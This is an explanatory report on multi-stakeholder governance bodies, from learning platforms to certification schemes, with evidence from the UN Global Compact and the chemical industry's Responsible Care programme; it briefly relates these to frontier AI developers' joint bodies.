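# Levels of engagement in multi-stakeholder AI safety initiatives, from shared learning to certification

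## What are the four levels of engagement?

A multi-stakeholder initiative is a voluntary body in which companies, civil society groups and sometimes governments work together to govern business conduct that the law does not reach. Most of the well-known ones date from the 1990s and 2000s and deal with forests, fisheries, clothing factories, mines or farm commodities. Some mainly help companies share what they have learned, while others write rules, send inspectors and label finished products. Management scholars have sorted these initiatives into four levels of increasing engagement: learning platforms, codes of conduct, auditing, and certification. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now handle part of their safety work through joint bodies of their own, so the question of how far a voluntary body goes applies to them too.

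Scholars have given these initiatives a dozen names, from "transnational private regulation" to "public-private partnerships". Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, found that the definitions share one requirement: at least two of three groups (governments, corporations and civil society) must cooperate. Civil society here mostly means non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The requirement is broad, and their table of 37 initiatives includes some in which one group decides and the others only give an opinion.

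De Bakker, Rasche and Ponte (2019) give a stricter definition in *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability*, a review of 293 articles. They require joint governance by stakeholders from both sides of the profit/non-profit or state/non-state divide, and they cite with approval a formula that gives business and societal groups an equal chance of input. The field is fairly large under either definition. One count they cite covers 45 initiatives, which together regulate more than 9,000 companies in over 170 countries.

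### Why such bodies arose

The usual explanation starts with supply chains that no single government has authority over. A clothing brand, for example, buys from a factory in a second country, which buys cloth from a third. Palazzo and Scherer (2010), in *The United Nations Global Compact as a learning approach*, add that companies can move production to wherever it costs least, and that a growing share goes to places without the rule of law, where nobody enforces social and environmental standards or where the authorities are corrupt.

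But governments did act on some global issues. *Accountability in a Global Economy* (Gilbert, Rasche and Waddock, 2011) points out that from the 1980s onward states wrote global rules to protect intellectual property, while child labour and forced labour in supply chains went largely unaddressed. The gap therefore seems to have been at least partly due to a lack of will. Companies also contributed to it. According to *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010), businesses mostly resisted mandatory rules on workers' rights, human rights and the environment, and did so vigorously, even as a growing number of large firms adopted voluntary ones.

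The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies well-managed forests, is the standard case. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments could agree only on vague recommendations about forests. NGOs meeting in parallel, together with some private firms, responded by launching their own scheme the following year. They left governments out of its structure because governments had failed to act. The UN Global Compact, by contrast, began within the United Nations. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, proposed it to business leaders at the World Economic Forum in 1999, after a long period in which the UN had treated multinational companies with some hostility.

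These bodies produce soft law, meaning rules that no court enforces. A company may still be less free to refuse them than the word "voluntary" suggests. Gilbert and colleagues observe that most big clothing brands require their suppliers to hold a certificate for labour conditions, so a factory that declines one loses the customer. Governments can also make soft law mandatory. Denmark and Sweden, for instance, have required their state-owned companies to follow a private initiative's reporting guidelines.

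Abbott and Snidal separate two problems that people tend to confuse when they talk about "standards". A technical standard, such as the shape of a plug, solves a coordination problem. Each firm gains more from using it as more firms adopt it, so it needs little policing. A rule against dumping waste addresses a prisoner's dilemma, in which all firms may be better off if all obey, but each gains by being the one that doesn't. The initiatives discussed here mostly face the second kind of problem, so they eventually have to deal with cheating.

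### The four levels

Mena and Palazzo take the scale from Palazzo and Scherer. They give an example only for the lowest level, but examples of the other levels are easy enough to find.

**Level 1 is the learning platform**, where organisations learn from one another's experience and signal their commitment. The example is the UN Global Compact, which by August 2010 had more than 6,100 business participants and more than 2,300 others. Companies that join commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report on their progress once a year. The Compact does not aim to measure or enforce their conduct. Ruggie (2002), in *The Theory and Practice of Learning Networks*, presented this as an explicit choice of a learning approach over a regulatory one, and thought it led critics to seriously underestimate the Compact.

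At **Level 2, the code of conduct**, the initiative writes rules, recommendations or guidelines and expects companies to apply them. The Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, for example, set out what a company should disclose about its social and environmental effects and how to compile the figures. By 2010, hundreds of companies in more than 60 countries were issuing reports on that model. A company could earn a plus sign beside its grade by having an outsider vouch for the report, but this was optional.

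At level 3, **auditing and compliance**, the initiative creates a mechanism, more or less independent of the companies, to monitor whether they follow its rules. It may accredit outside organisations to do the monitoring. The Fair Labor Association, which has dealt with working conditions since 1999, has a code of conduct, monitors compliance and publishes the results.

**Level 4, the label or certificate.** A certificate is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a stated standard, and its issuer can withdraw it. The Forest Stewardship Council accredits certification bodies, which inspect forests against its standard. A chain-of-custody system then tracks the wood through each step of production so that the end product can also carry the label. The scheme covered 131 million hectares at the start of 2011. Certificates usually expire. Under SA 8000, a labour standard for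 individual factories, they last three years, and inspectors make unannounced visits during that time.

The line between the first two levels is less firm than it looks. The Global Compact's ten principles are, on an ordinary reading, a code of conduct. ISO 26000, the International Organization for Standardization's guidance on social responsibility, consists of recommendations, which the definition of level 2 explicitly mentions. Yet Mena and Palazzo treat neither as rule-making. They seem to base the distinction on whether a text is meant to be binding, which is harder to judge from a document than whether there is an auditor.

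### Seven criteria of legitimacy

Mena and Palazzo present the four levels only as a preliminary to their main question, which is when an unelected private body deserves the authority to make rules. They borrow a distinction from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Input legitimacy is how far people accept rules because of the way the body made them (government by the people). Output legitimacy is how far the rules solve the problem (government for the people). To develop both concepts, they use deliberative democracy, the theory associated with Jürgen Habermas that legitimate decisions come out of public argument among those affected. This is a sensible choice because an initiative has no electorate, so theories based on voting don't apply to it.

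Four of the criteria concern input. The first is inclusion, which means that the people affected by the rules take part. The number of participants alone doesn't establish this. The EU Water Initiative, which dealt with water in sub-Saharan Africa, had European participants but too few African ones. The second is procedural fairness, which concerns whether participants can influence the decision. The Fair Labor Association gives companies, NGOs and academics equal numbers of board seats. In the Kimberley Process, which deals with the diamond trade, companies and NGOs take part in consultations, but only governments make decisions.

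Consensual orientation, the third criterion, is the least concrete of the four. The idea is that members should argue in good faith and be ready to change their minds, since otherwise the body is merely a place to bargain. Mena and Palazzo accept that full consensus is unlikely among groups with conflicting aims and settle for reasonable disagreement. They propose measuring consensual orientation by counting, from the minutes of board meetings, how often participants changed position after hearing someone else's argument, which would require accurate minutes. The last input criterion is transparency, both about how the body makes its rules and about how each company performs against them.

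The simplest criterion on the output side is coverage, the share of companies relevant to the problem that the rules bind. Mena and Palazzo expect coverage to keep growing once enough competitors have joined, because staying out begins to look like a disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with the prisoner's dilemma, in which following the rules remains against a firm's interest however many others follow them. This growth probably requires outside pressure, such as buyers who insist that their suppliers join, and most of Mena and Palazzo's examples do involve such buyers or prominent brands.

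Efficacy is how well a rule fits the problem. A rule may demand too little, suit large Western brands but overwhelm small producers, or cause a new harm while fixing the old one. Critics have long complained that voluntary codes target the cheapest changes in behaviour. Enforcement means that somebody verifies compliance and that a breach has consequences.

An initiative can gain on one criterion and lose on another. In the 1990s, companies, NGOs, unions and universities negotiated the Fair Labor Association's code. They could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China, and the unions and some of the NGOs walked out. Wide inclusion had made agreement harder, and the walkout left the body less inclusive. By contrast, transparency helps enforcement, because a company has more reason to comply when outsiders can see whether it does. Mena and Palazzo offer no weights for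 trading off the criteria. Their paper is conceptual, with one worked comparison of two forest schemes and no statistical test of whether bodies that score well achieve more.

The paper applies the legitimacy criteria only from level 2 upward, on the grounds that legitimacy concerns the right to make and enforce rules, and a level 1 learning platform makes none. This is reasonable in principle, but it has the odd result that learning platforms are never assessed. Who takes part and what the body publishes also matter at level 1, at least if companies join partly to be seen as responsible, and the definition of level 1 lists signalling commitment as one of its functions.

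### Who does the checking

Mena and Palazzo distinguish four types of monitoring:

- Self-monitoring: the company checks its own compliance.
- First-party monitoring: the initiative, or one of the parties to it, does the check.
- Second-party monitoring: an external audit company, such as PricewaterhouseCoopers, does it for a fee.
- Third-party monitoring: an independent civil society or governmental organisation does it, with or without accreditation.

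They expect the least compliance from self-monitoring, since a company can cheat or report falsely and nobody can verify its reports. They expect the most from third-party monitoring, which they compare to the separation of powers because one body writes the standard and another enforces it. They rank commercial auditors between the two because the auditors are paid.

The comparison with the separation of powers is a good one, but the line between second-party and third-party monitoring is hard to draw. Mena and Palazzo credit the Forest Stewardship Council with third-party monitoring because its certification bodies are independent and accredited, but they do not discuss who pays those bodies. If the forest company pays, the same inspection would count as second-party under their own definition. It is clearer to define a third-party audit as a check by a body independent of both the audited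 firm and the author of the standard, and to report separately who pays for it. A commercial auditor can then count as a third party, and the reader can decide how much the fee matters.

Independent monitoring is expensive, and a supplier that sells to several brands may face several inspections under different schemes. People also dispute whether formally independent inspections are reliable. Activists, for example, have accused the Forest Stewardship Council of leaving inspections to certifiers that do not respect its principles.

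### Is it a ladder?

"Increasing engagement" suggests that a level 4 body requires more of its members than a level 2 body. The two forest schemes that Mena and Palazzo compare are a good test of this, because both issue certificates and so are at the same level. They are the Forest Stewardship Council and its rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, founded in the 1990s.

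The Council's standard concerns the condition of the forest, while the Initiative's standard, at the time of the comparison, concerned management responsibilities and procedures. An outcome standard sets a result that a firm or product must achieve, such as an emission limit, while a process standard sets how a firm must work, such as by keeping a risk register. A company can fully satisfy a process standard and still get bad results. The Initiative had also begun with self-monitoring, and although it later accredited independent certifiers, third-party monitoring remained optional. The two certificates are at the same level of engagement, but they differ in what they require and how compliance is monitored. A code of conduct without certification that set a hard limit on clear-cutting might well demand more of a logging company than a certificate for orderly management.

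Learning platforms are the lowest level of engagement, but their definition still allows them to expel members. A platform that requires an annual report can remove companies that fail to send one, without judging what the reports contain. It would then have a sanction that many codes of conduct lack.

Only levels 2, 3 and 4 build on one another, because an auditor needs a rule to audit against and a certificate with no check behind it is just a claim. Level 1 is independent of them. A body can certify forests without ever having run a forum for sharing experience, or it can do both.

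The term "engagement" conflates four things that can vary separately: a body's function, the strictness of its rules, the independence of its checks, and who takes part in governing it. The Global Compact, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Kimberley Process differ greatly on these. Under the Kimberley Process, governments certify that shipments of rough diamonds have not financed rebel movements.

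| | UN Global Compact | Forest Stewardship Council | Kimberley Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Learning, with a yearly report from each company | Writes a standard, accredits certifiers, licenses a label | Certificates for shipments of rough diamonds |
| Strictness | Ten broad principles and no measurement against them | An outcome standard for the condition of the forest | One narrow requirement about the diamonds' origin |
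| Independence of the check | No check of conduct; companies describe their own progress | Outside certifiers, with a separate accreditor above them | The governments that write the rules also issue the certificates |
| Who takes part | Companies and non-business participants, under the United Nations | Members in economic, social and environmental chambers with equal votes; no governments | Governments decide; companies and NGOs give advice |

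The Kimberley Process belongs on level 4 with the Forest Stewardship Council by function, but the independence of its check is closer to what Mena and Palazzo call first-party monitoring, because parties to the scheme do the certifying. It meets Mena and Palazzo's definition of a multi-stakeholder initiative because it involves three groups, but it is hard to see how it could meet the stricter definition, which requires an equal chance of input. Knowing that a body "certifies" is therefore enough to fill in only the first row of the table.

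Some theory supports considering these features separately. Gilbert and colleagues summarise Michael Behnam and Tammy MacLean's analysis of decoupling, in which a company adopts a standard on paper but carries on as before. Behnam and MacLean argue that companies are more likely to build a standard into daily work when its expectations are clear, adoption is costly, members must show evidence of compliance and breaches bring significant sanctions. None of these traits belongs to a single level, since a code can be more precise and more expensive to follow than a certification scheme. Their argument draws on institutional theory, so it helps identify which features to examine but doesn't establish how much each one matters.

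### Other ways of sorting the same bodies

Gilbert and colleagues sort standards into four types and do not rank them. Principle-based standards, such as the Global Compact, offer broad values as a starting point for dialogue. Certification standards, such as the Forest Stewardship Council's, involve verification against fixed criteria. Reporting standards, such as the Global Reporting Initiative's, govern what companies disclose. Process standards give methods for managing responsibility inside a firm; the main example is AA1000, a set of standards for dealing with stakeholders and assuring reports. (This is a narrower use of "process standard" than the one above.)

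This typology has one clear advantage over the four levels because it gives reporting its own category. The four-level scale has to class a reporting guideline as a code of conduct, although a company can comply with it fully by disclosing dreadful practices. However, the typology blurs auditing into certification. It counts the Fair Labor Association as a certification standard because the association monitors compliance, so the difference between level 3 and level 4 disappears. The three authors acknowledge that no complete taxonomy exists and that the categories overlap. SA 8000, for example, certifies factories and also prescribes management systems. The types have still proved practical. Schönherr, Vogel-Pöschl and colleagues used them to compare the design of 50 standards.

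The phrase "code of conduct" also has different meanings in these papers. Gilbert and colleagues use it only for a document that a single firm writes for itself, while on the four-level scale it means a text that a multi-stakeholder body writes for many firms.

De Bakker and colleagues use only two types, certification-based and principle-based, depending on whether anyone verifies compliance. That division roughly matches the step from level 2 to level 3, which is probably the most important boundary on the scale to remember. *What can standards achieve*, a German guide for companies by Agentur für Wirtschaft & Entwicklung, similarly distinguishes certification from participation-based standards.

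In *The Governance Triangle*, Abbott and Snidal (2009) start instead with the question of who governs. They draw a triangle whose corners are states, firms and NGOs, and place each scheme as a point inside it. The larger a group's share in governing the scheme, the closer the point lies to that group's corner. The triangle has seven zones: three in which a single group dominates, three in which two groups share control, and one in the middle for all three. They treat a scheme's functions separately, and list these as making, promoting and implementing rules, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions.

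The triangle describes the Kimberley Process much better than the four levels do, because it shows at once that governments dominate. But it is imprecise, because a single point has to sum up a scheme in which one group may write the rules while another does the monitoring, and in which the groups' shares shift over the years. Abbott and Snidal describe their placements as approximate for these reasons. The triangle also doesn't show how strict a scheme is, so a demanding scheme and a weak one can have the same position.

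Reviewers now sometimes assess standard-setters on several dimensions instead of a single scale. The Smith School's *Governing climate credibility* (2026), an Oxford review of five bodies that write climate and sustainability standards, assesses each on four: governance and accountability, independence, strategy and purpose, and process and technical rigour. It rightly treats independence as a separate dimension. The four levels of engagement are still useful shorthand for what a body does, as long as readers don't use them to infer its governance, independence or rigour.

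### Why an all-company body is a trade association

All the definitions so far require at least two kinds of member, so a body made up only of companies fails even the generous test of Mena and Palazzo. De Bakker and colleagues exclude industry-driven initiatives from their review when these have little or no representation from outside business. The governance triangle places firms and industry groups that regulate their own practices or their suppliers' in the firms' corner. OECD's background note for policy makers, *The role of sustainability initiatives in mandatory due diligence*, also lists industry schemes separately from multi-stakeholder and government-backed ones. Strictly, then, an all-company body such as the Frontier Model Forum is a trade association, whatever the public importance of its subject.

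Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme from 1985, is one doubtful case. It appears in Mena and Palazzo's table, although its outside groups are only consulted or lack the power to influence decisions. If an advisory panel is enough, almost any trade association could qualify as multi-stakeholder by appointing one. The stricter definition avoids this problem because it depends on who governs the initiative.

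A trade association can run a learning platform, write a code, hire auditors or issue certificates, so the four levels apply to it unchanged. Coverage, efficacy and enforcement also apply unchanged, but inclusion and procedural fairness do not. When the members are the companies that the rules bind, the people who bear the harm have no vote, and equal votes among the companies do not help them.

This can change, as it did at the Sustainable Forestry Initiative under heavy criticism from NGOs such as Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network. When Mena and Palazzo examined it, the Initiative had a board of 18 with economic, social and environmental chambers. Decisions needed approval from at least 80 per cent of those present, including at least two representatives from each chamber. From 2010, the standard also required companies to disclose their audit results. They judged that the scheme,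 which a trade association had founded, had taken about ten years to match, or nearly match, the Forest Stewardship Council on input legitimacy.

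## Do learning forums and codes of conduct change what firms do?

Learning platforms and codes of conduct (levels 1 and 2) usually leave each company to report on itself. The best-documented cases are the UN Global Compact and the early years of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which required no outside certification in the United States before 2002. Companies that joined the Compact adopted more policies, but their conduct did not visibly improve. The main pollution studies of Responsible Care also found no benefit among members. It is much less certain that joining made companies' conduct worse, and a study of chemical accidents had results favourable to the programme.

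### What the Global Compact asks of its members

John Ruggie, who did much of the thinking behind the UN Global Compact, expected companies to learn from case studies. A company writes up how it has applied the Compact's ten principles. Participants from the UN, business, labour and civil society discuss these cases and try to agree on what counts as good practice. The Compact then publishes the agreed definitions and the cases online for other companies to use. Ruggie hoped that good practices would drive out bad ones through dialogue, transparency, advocacy and competition.

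The case for learning forums assumes that companies fall short mainly because they don't know how to do better, or don't mix with others who do. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, contrast this with the view that compliance costs money, so companies will shirk unless somebody checks on them. The UN Global Compact is a good test case because it does little checking. A company joins by sending a letter of support from its chief executive. Each year it must report that it still supports the Compact, describe the practical steps it has taken and give some measurement of outcomes. At first the report had to cover only two of the Compact's four issue areas. Since 2009, companies have had to cover all four by their fifth year.

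Nobody verifies these reports. Outsiders can complain to the Compact about "systematic and egregious abuses", but when Berliner and Prakash were writing, its website listed neither the complaints nor their results. The Compact's own review for 2008 cited a survey of 40 large companies, whose reports focused more on commitments and management systems than on performance.

A company that never reported could remain in the Compact for four years, or two after the 2009 changes. By March 2011, the Compact had excluded more than 2,000 companies, according to Common Dreams (2011). Inspectors who had reviewed the Compact still complained that it lacked adequate entry criteria and effective monitoring. Failure to report was the only ground for automatic removal, so the exclusions provide little evidence of how companies behaved beyond whether they filed reports.

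Georg Kell, then the Compact's executive director, accepted most of this description in a 2010 interview. He said the Compact "does not make judgments" and had deliberately kept the entry barrier low, so that companies with serious problems could join, learn from others and improve.

### Did members behave better?

Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 listed US companies from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which had joined the UN Global Compact by the end of 2009. They measured conduct with ratings from KLD, whose analysts marked each company yes or no on lists of "strengths" and "concerns". A recycling programme or a written human rights policy counts as a strength. Concerns include hazardous waste, substantial emissions and major recent controversies over labour in the supply chain.

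Berliner and Prakash treat the concerns as the better guide to conduct because they cost more to fix. This seems right, at least for the environment, since an earlier study by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's environmental concerns were associated with companies' past and future pollution, while its environmental strengths were not.

The main comparison, a difference-in-differences, takes the change in members' ratings after they joined and subtracts the change in non-members' ratings over the same years. This removes any fixed differences between companies and any trend common to all of them. On this measure, joining added about 1.1 strengths and 0.5 concerns per company. Half a concern is a lot in this sample, because 83 per cent of the companies had none. Berliner and Prakash then compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profits, and in a second version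 also from the same industry. This reduced the estimated rise in concerns by roughly a third to a half.

The main weakness, apart from the small number of members, is when companies join. Future members already had more concerns than other companies before joining, and Berliner and Prakash interpret joining as a response to reputational trouble. If a company joins because a scandal is developing, its concerns will probably rise afterwards whether or not membership has any effect. Matching on size, profits and industry does not solve this.

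Berliner and Prakash also try an instrumental variable, a factor that affects a company's conduct only by affecting whether it joins. They use the number of other companies in the same sector that had already joined. With this instrument, the estimated rise in concerns is about five times as large. That seems more likely to reflect a flawed instrument than great harm from joining because others did. For example, a campaign against a whole sector could push its companies to join the Compact and also expose more of their misconduct.

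The study is therefore good evidence that, among large US companies, members did not behave better than non-members, and weaker evidence that joining made conduct worse. It does not cover small or non-US companies.

Earlier research on the Compact was more favourable, but it mostly measured other outcomes. Bernhagen and Mitchell found that, among the world's 2,000 largest companies, members were more likely to have human rights policies and to appear on a list of the 100 "most sustainable" corporations. Mwangi, Rieth and Schmitz found that, among the largest car makers and utilities, members were more likely to report under the Global Reporting Initiative's standards. Hamann and colleagues found that membership had no effect on human rights due diligence at the 100 largest companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange. Berliner and Prakash object that none of these studies accounted for differences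 between companies that choose to join and those that don't.

### Can a forum succeed even if its members don't improve?

Defenders of the Compact can reply that this is the wrong test, because a learning forum produces shared norms that may later become rules that bind everyone. Rasche, Waddock and McIntosh argue that the Compact's discussions gradually "socialise" companies into new rules. An article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United Nations Global Compact* suggests that the low bar may have been deliberate, because it attracted enough members for the Compact to claim legitimacy as a rule-setter. Membership did grow, and a hostile LSE blog post written about two decades after the launch reports that the Compact claimed commitments from more than 16,000 chief executives in 161 countries.

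This reply has some merit. If norms spread from members to non-members, both groups may improve by the same amount, and a comparison between them will wrongly show that the forum had no effect. But this can explain only why members did no better than non-members, not why members' concerns rose faster.

None of the studies discussed here tests the reply directly. To do so, a researcher would have to trace a later rule back to a forum and show that the rule would have come later, or been weaker, without it. Marques (2013), in *A League of Their Own*, a preliminary draft, comes closer than most. He first sets out the process that supporters expected:

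1. NGOs put pressure on companies with well-known brands.
2. Leading companies work out norms and good practices with NGOs in a shared forum.
3. Markets and institutions then press the laggards to adopt them.

Marques studied 25 years of the clothing industry, using 21 interviews and 86 archival sources. Competing codes multiplied, though supporters had expected the industry to converge on a multi-stakeholder body. He notes that industries that have converged have usually done so on codes from bodies run by business alone. So even if discussion leads to rules, companies may write them without the other participants. His study covers a single industry and doesn't compare it with one that lacked such forums.

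*Can Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives Improve Global Supply Chains?* (Soundararajan, Brown and Wicks, 2019) is also discouraging. It describes a shift from policing suppliers to more collaborative initiatives, such as the UK's Ethical Trading Initiative, and reports that these have not yet brought sustained improvements in factories in developing countries. However, the paper is theoretical and relies on other people's case studies.

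Evidence is lacking partly because accessible quantitative data are often missing, as de Bakker and colleagues note in their review. Only 54 of the articles they reviewed dealt solely with principle-based initiatives such as the Compact, compared with 229 on certification. For now, the defenders' reply is a reasonable hypothesis. Berliner and Prakash are fairly sympathetic to it and suggest treating the Compact as a first step towards a stronger programme. The steps they could point to were shorter reporting deadlines and more expulsions for missing them.

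### Responsible Care without sanctions

Responsible Care was a code of conduct with a learning forum attached, so it gives some evidence on both levels. It was also influential, with versions in 45 countries by 2000 according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

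All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt Responsible Care. It consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes were process standards and set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could in practice meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

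Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law also restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. The association relied on thousands of meetings a year, in which leading companies could advise or embarrass the laggards.

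### How adverse selection works

A scheme like this may attract the wrong companies, a problem known as adverse selection. In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) distinguishes this from free riding and from moral hazard, in which a company slackens after joining because nobody can observe or enforce its effort. He draws on several earlier studies, including his and Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade-association programmes.

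Adverse selection develops in steps:

1. Outsiders cannot easily tell a clean company from a dirty one, so they take membership as a sign of good conduct.
2. Membership is worth most to the dirtiest companies, which have the most to fear from lawsuits, regulators and campaigners.
3. Without checks or expulsions, membership costs a dirty company little more than a clean one, because it can join without cleaning up.
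4. Dirty companies therefore join in disproportionate numbers, and the average member becomes worse than the average outsider.
5. If outsiders notice, they stop trusting the sign. Clean companies then gain less from membership and may leave, which lowers the average further.

A credible sanction interrupts the process at step 3, because a dirty company then has to pay for real improvements or risk public expulsion.

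There are other reasons for joining, and they don't all attract bad companies. King and Lenox mention DuPont, which is so large that it bears much of the harm when the industry's reputation suffers, and may want to join even if others free ride. A dirty company may also join because it has the most to learn. As Kell's defence of the low entry barrier makes clear, a learning platform is meant for such companies. A forum full of laggards is a problem only if outsiders take membership as evidence of good conduct, or if the laggards fail to learn.

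### What King and Lenox found

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government database in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covers 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Total emissions would have been a poor measure, since a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of methanol and a large plant emits more than a small one. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For every sector and year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

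*relative emissions = actual emissions − (a + b₁ × size + b₂ × size²)*

Here *size* is based on the number of employees, and *a*, *b₁* and *b₂* are estimates for that sector in that year. A positive score means that a plant is dirtier than its size and sector would predict. (They standardised the scores and averaged them across each company's plants.)

King and Lenox found that in 1990, companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members, even after allowing for size, public visibility and how far each company specialised in chemicals. Companies in dirtier sectors were also more likely to belong. Both findings fit adverse selection up to step 4. But King and Lenox found no sign of step 5, in which dirty companies rush to join and clean ones leave. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, though, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

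The result on improvement is weaker, and King and Lenox describe the claim that members improved more slowly as only "weakly supported". Members' relative emissions did improve more slowly than those of non-members with similar starting points and other characteristics. Adjusting for starting points matters because dirty companies usually improve faster than clean ones. Without any adjustment, the correlation between membership and relative improvement was practically zero. When King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect.

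King and Lenox also tested whether the programme's benefits had spread to the whole industry, which is similar to the argument made in defence of the Compact. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 per cent over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly reductions increased by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined, but they have no other industry for comparison, so the programme may have had nothing to do with the faster reductions.

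### Did membership cause harm?

People often confuse three claims about these programmes. Showing that members perform worse than non-members when they join requires only comparing the two groups at that time. Showing that members improve more slowly requires following both groups for years. Showing that membership causes harm is hardest, because it requires estimating what the same companies would have done if they had not joined.

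Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, make the strongest case that a code of conduct can do harm. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care had 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals about four years of progress.

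Their method relies on the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each plant pollutes separately. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This may make Responsible Care cheaper or more attractive for Dow, which would then bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. If the pressure in New Jersey has no other effect in Louisiana, a change in pollution there can be attributed to membership. They also used instruments based on the sub-industry's participation rate and on whether the company belonged to the association before the programme began.

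The New Jersey argument fails if a company responds to local pressure by moving dirty production to its other plants, because pollution in Louisiana would then rise for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for invalid instruments, but such tests cannot prove an instrument is valid.

The estimate is also sensitive to the details of the analysis. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an undated working-paper version of the study, covers 2,735 plants and measures air pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members' pollution was roughly 20 per cent higher than non-members', but the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent after a correction for which companies had joined. Most of the apparent harm was therefore adverse selection. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase, so the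 main result was consistent with no effect. In the unadjusted figures, members' pollution per employee fell faster than non-members', by 11.8 per cent a year compared with 2.6 per cent.

| Claim | Berliner and Prakash (Global Compact) | King and Lenox (Responsible Care) | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (Responsible Care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members perform worse at entry | Supported for concerns, though members also had more strengths | Strongly supported | Members' plants polluted more on average; no separate test at entry |
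| Members improve more slowly | Supported: concerns rose relative to non-members | Weakly supported | Depends on the adjustment for which companies joined |
| Membership causes harm | Possible, but companies may join when trouble is coming | Not established | Supported in the published version, not in the working paper's main result |

The evidence that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care is thus much stronger than the evidence that joining made them pollute more. The program probably did not reduce its members' pollution in these years and may have increased it somewhat.

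The programme seems to have had a different effect on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years, again correcting for which companies joined, and found results favourable to the programme. This is a little surprising, since the programme was the same and still lacked outside checks. One possible explanation is that companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents. The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* put the US chemical industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Neighbours, by contrast, bear much of the cost of routine pollution. King and Lenox had argued that shared knowledge should help most where the improvement is also profitable for the company that makes it. If so, a forum can work without sanctions when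 its members mainly lack know-how, but it will struggle when they know what to do and would rather not pay for it.

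## Do audits and certificates change what firms do?

Audits and certificates (levels 3 and 4) are the usual remedy when members know what to do but don't want to pay for it. They sometimes work. Economists could detect no effect on pollution or accidents when the US chemical industry made outside certification compulsory, but factories in the Indian state of Gujarat cut their pollution after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. A palm oil certificate reduced deforestation in Indonesia, while a timber certificate had no detectable effect on deforestation in Mexico. How an audit is set up seems to matter at least as much as whether there is one.

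### Responsible Care after certification

Responsible Care is the closest thing to a test of whether firms change what they do when an initiative moves up a level of engagement. Its members assessed themselves until the 2000s, when the association added outside auditors to the existing programme.

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, was under some pressure to do this. According to a 2006 article in *Quality Digest*, the share of the programme that went beyond legal requirements had fallen from 87 per cent in 1988 to 25 per cent by 2002. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and few outsiders recognised or supported the programme. A voluntary peer review had existed since 1996, but the reviewers checked only whether a company had suitable management systems, and did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions.

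The American Chemistry Council began requiring its members to be certified under its Responsible Care program in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited auditing firms visit each company's headquarters and some of its plants. The company can choose between the council's own management standard and one that combines it with ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. Both are process standards, so an auditor checks that the company sets goals, acts on them and reviews the results, but neither standard limits emissions. The council's *Responsible Care Overview* still lists third-party audits as a requirement.

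*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other US chemical plants, using instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, and a variety of other models gave the same result.

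In a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), with the same main title and a sample of 935 plants, members' plants cut their air emissions by about 27,600 pounds more than non-members' plants did, although this difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. There was no significant difference in proportional terms. The proportional measure is fairer because members' plants emitted nearly twice as much on average, so the same percentage cut removes more pounds from them. However, the proportional estimate, a rise of about 5 per cent, is imprecise. Its standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 per cent to a rise of about 25 per cent.

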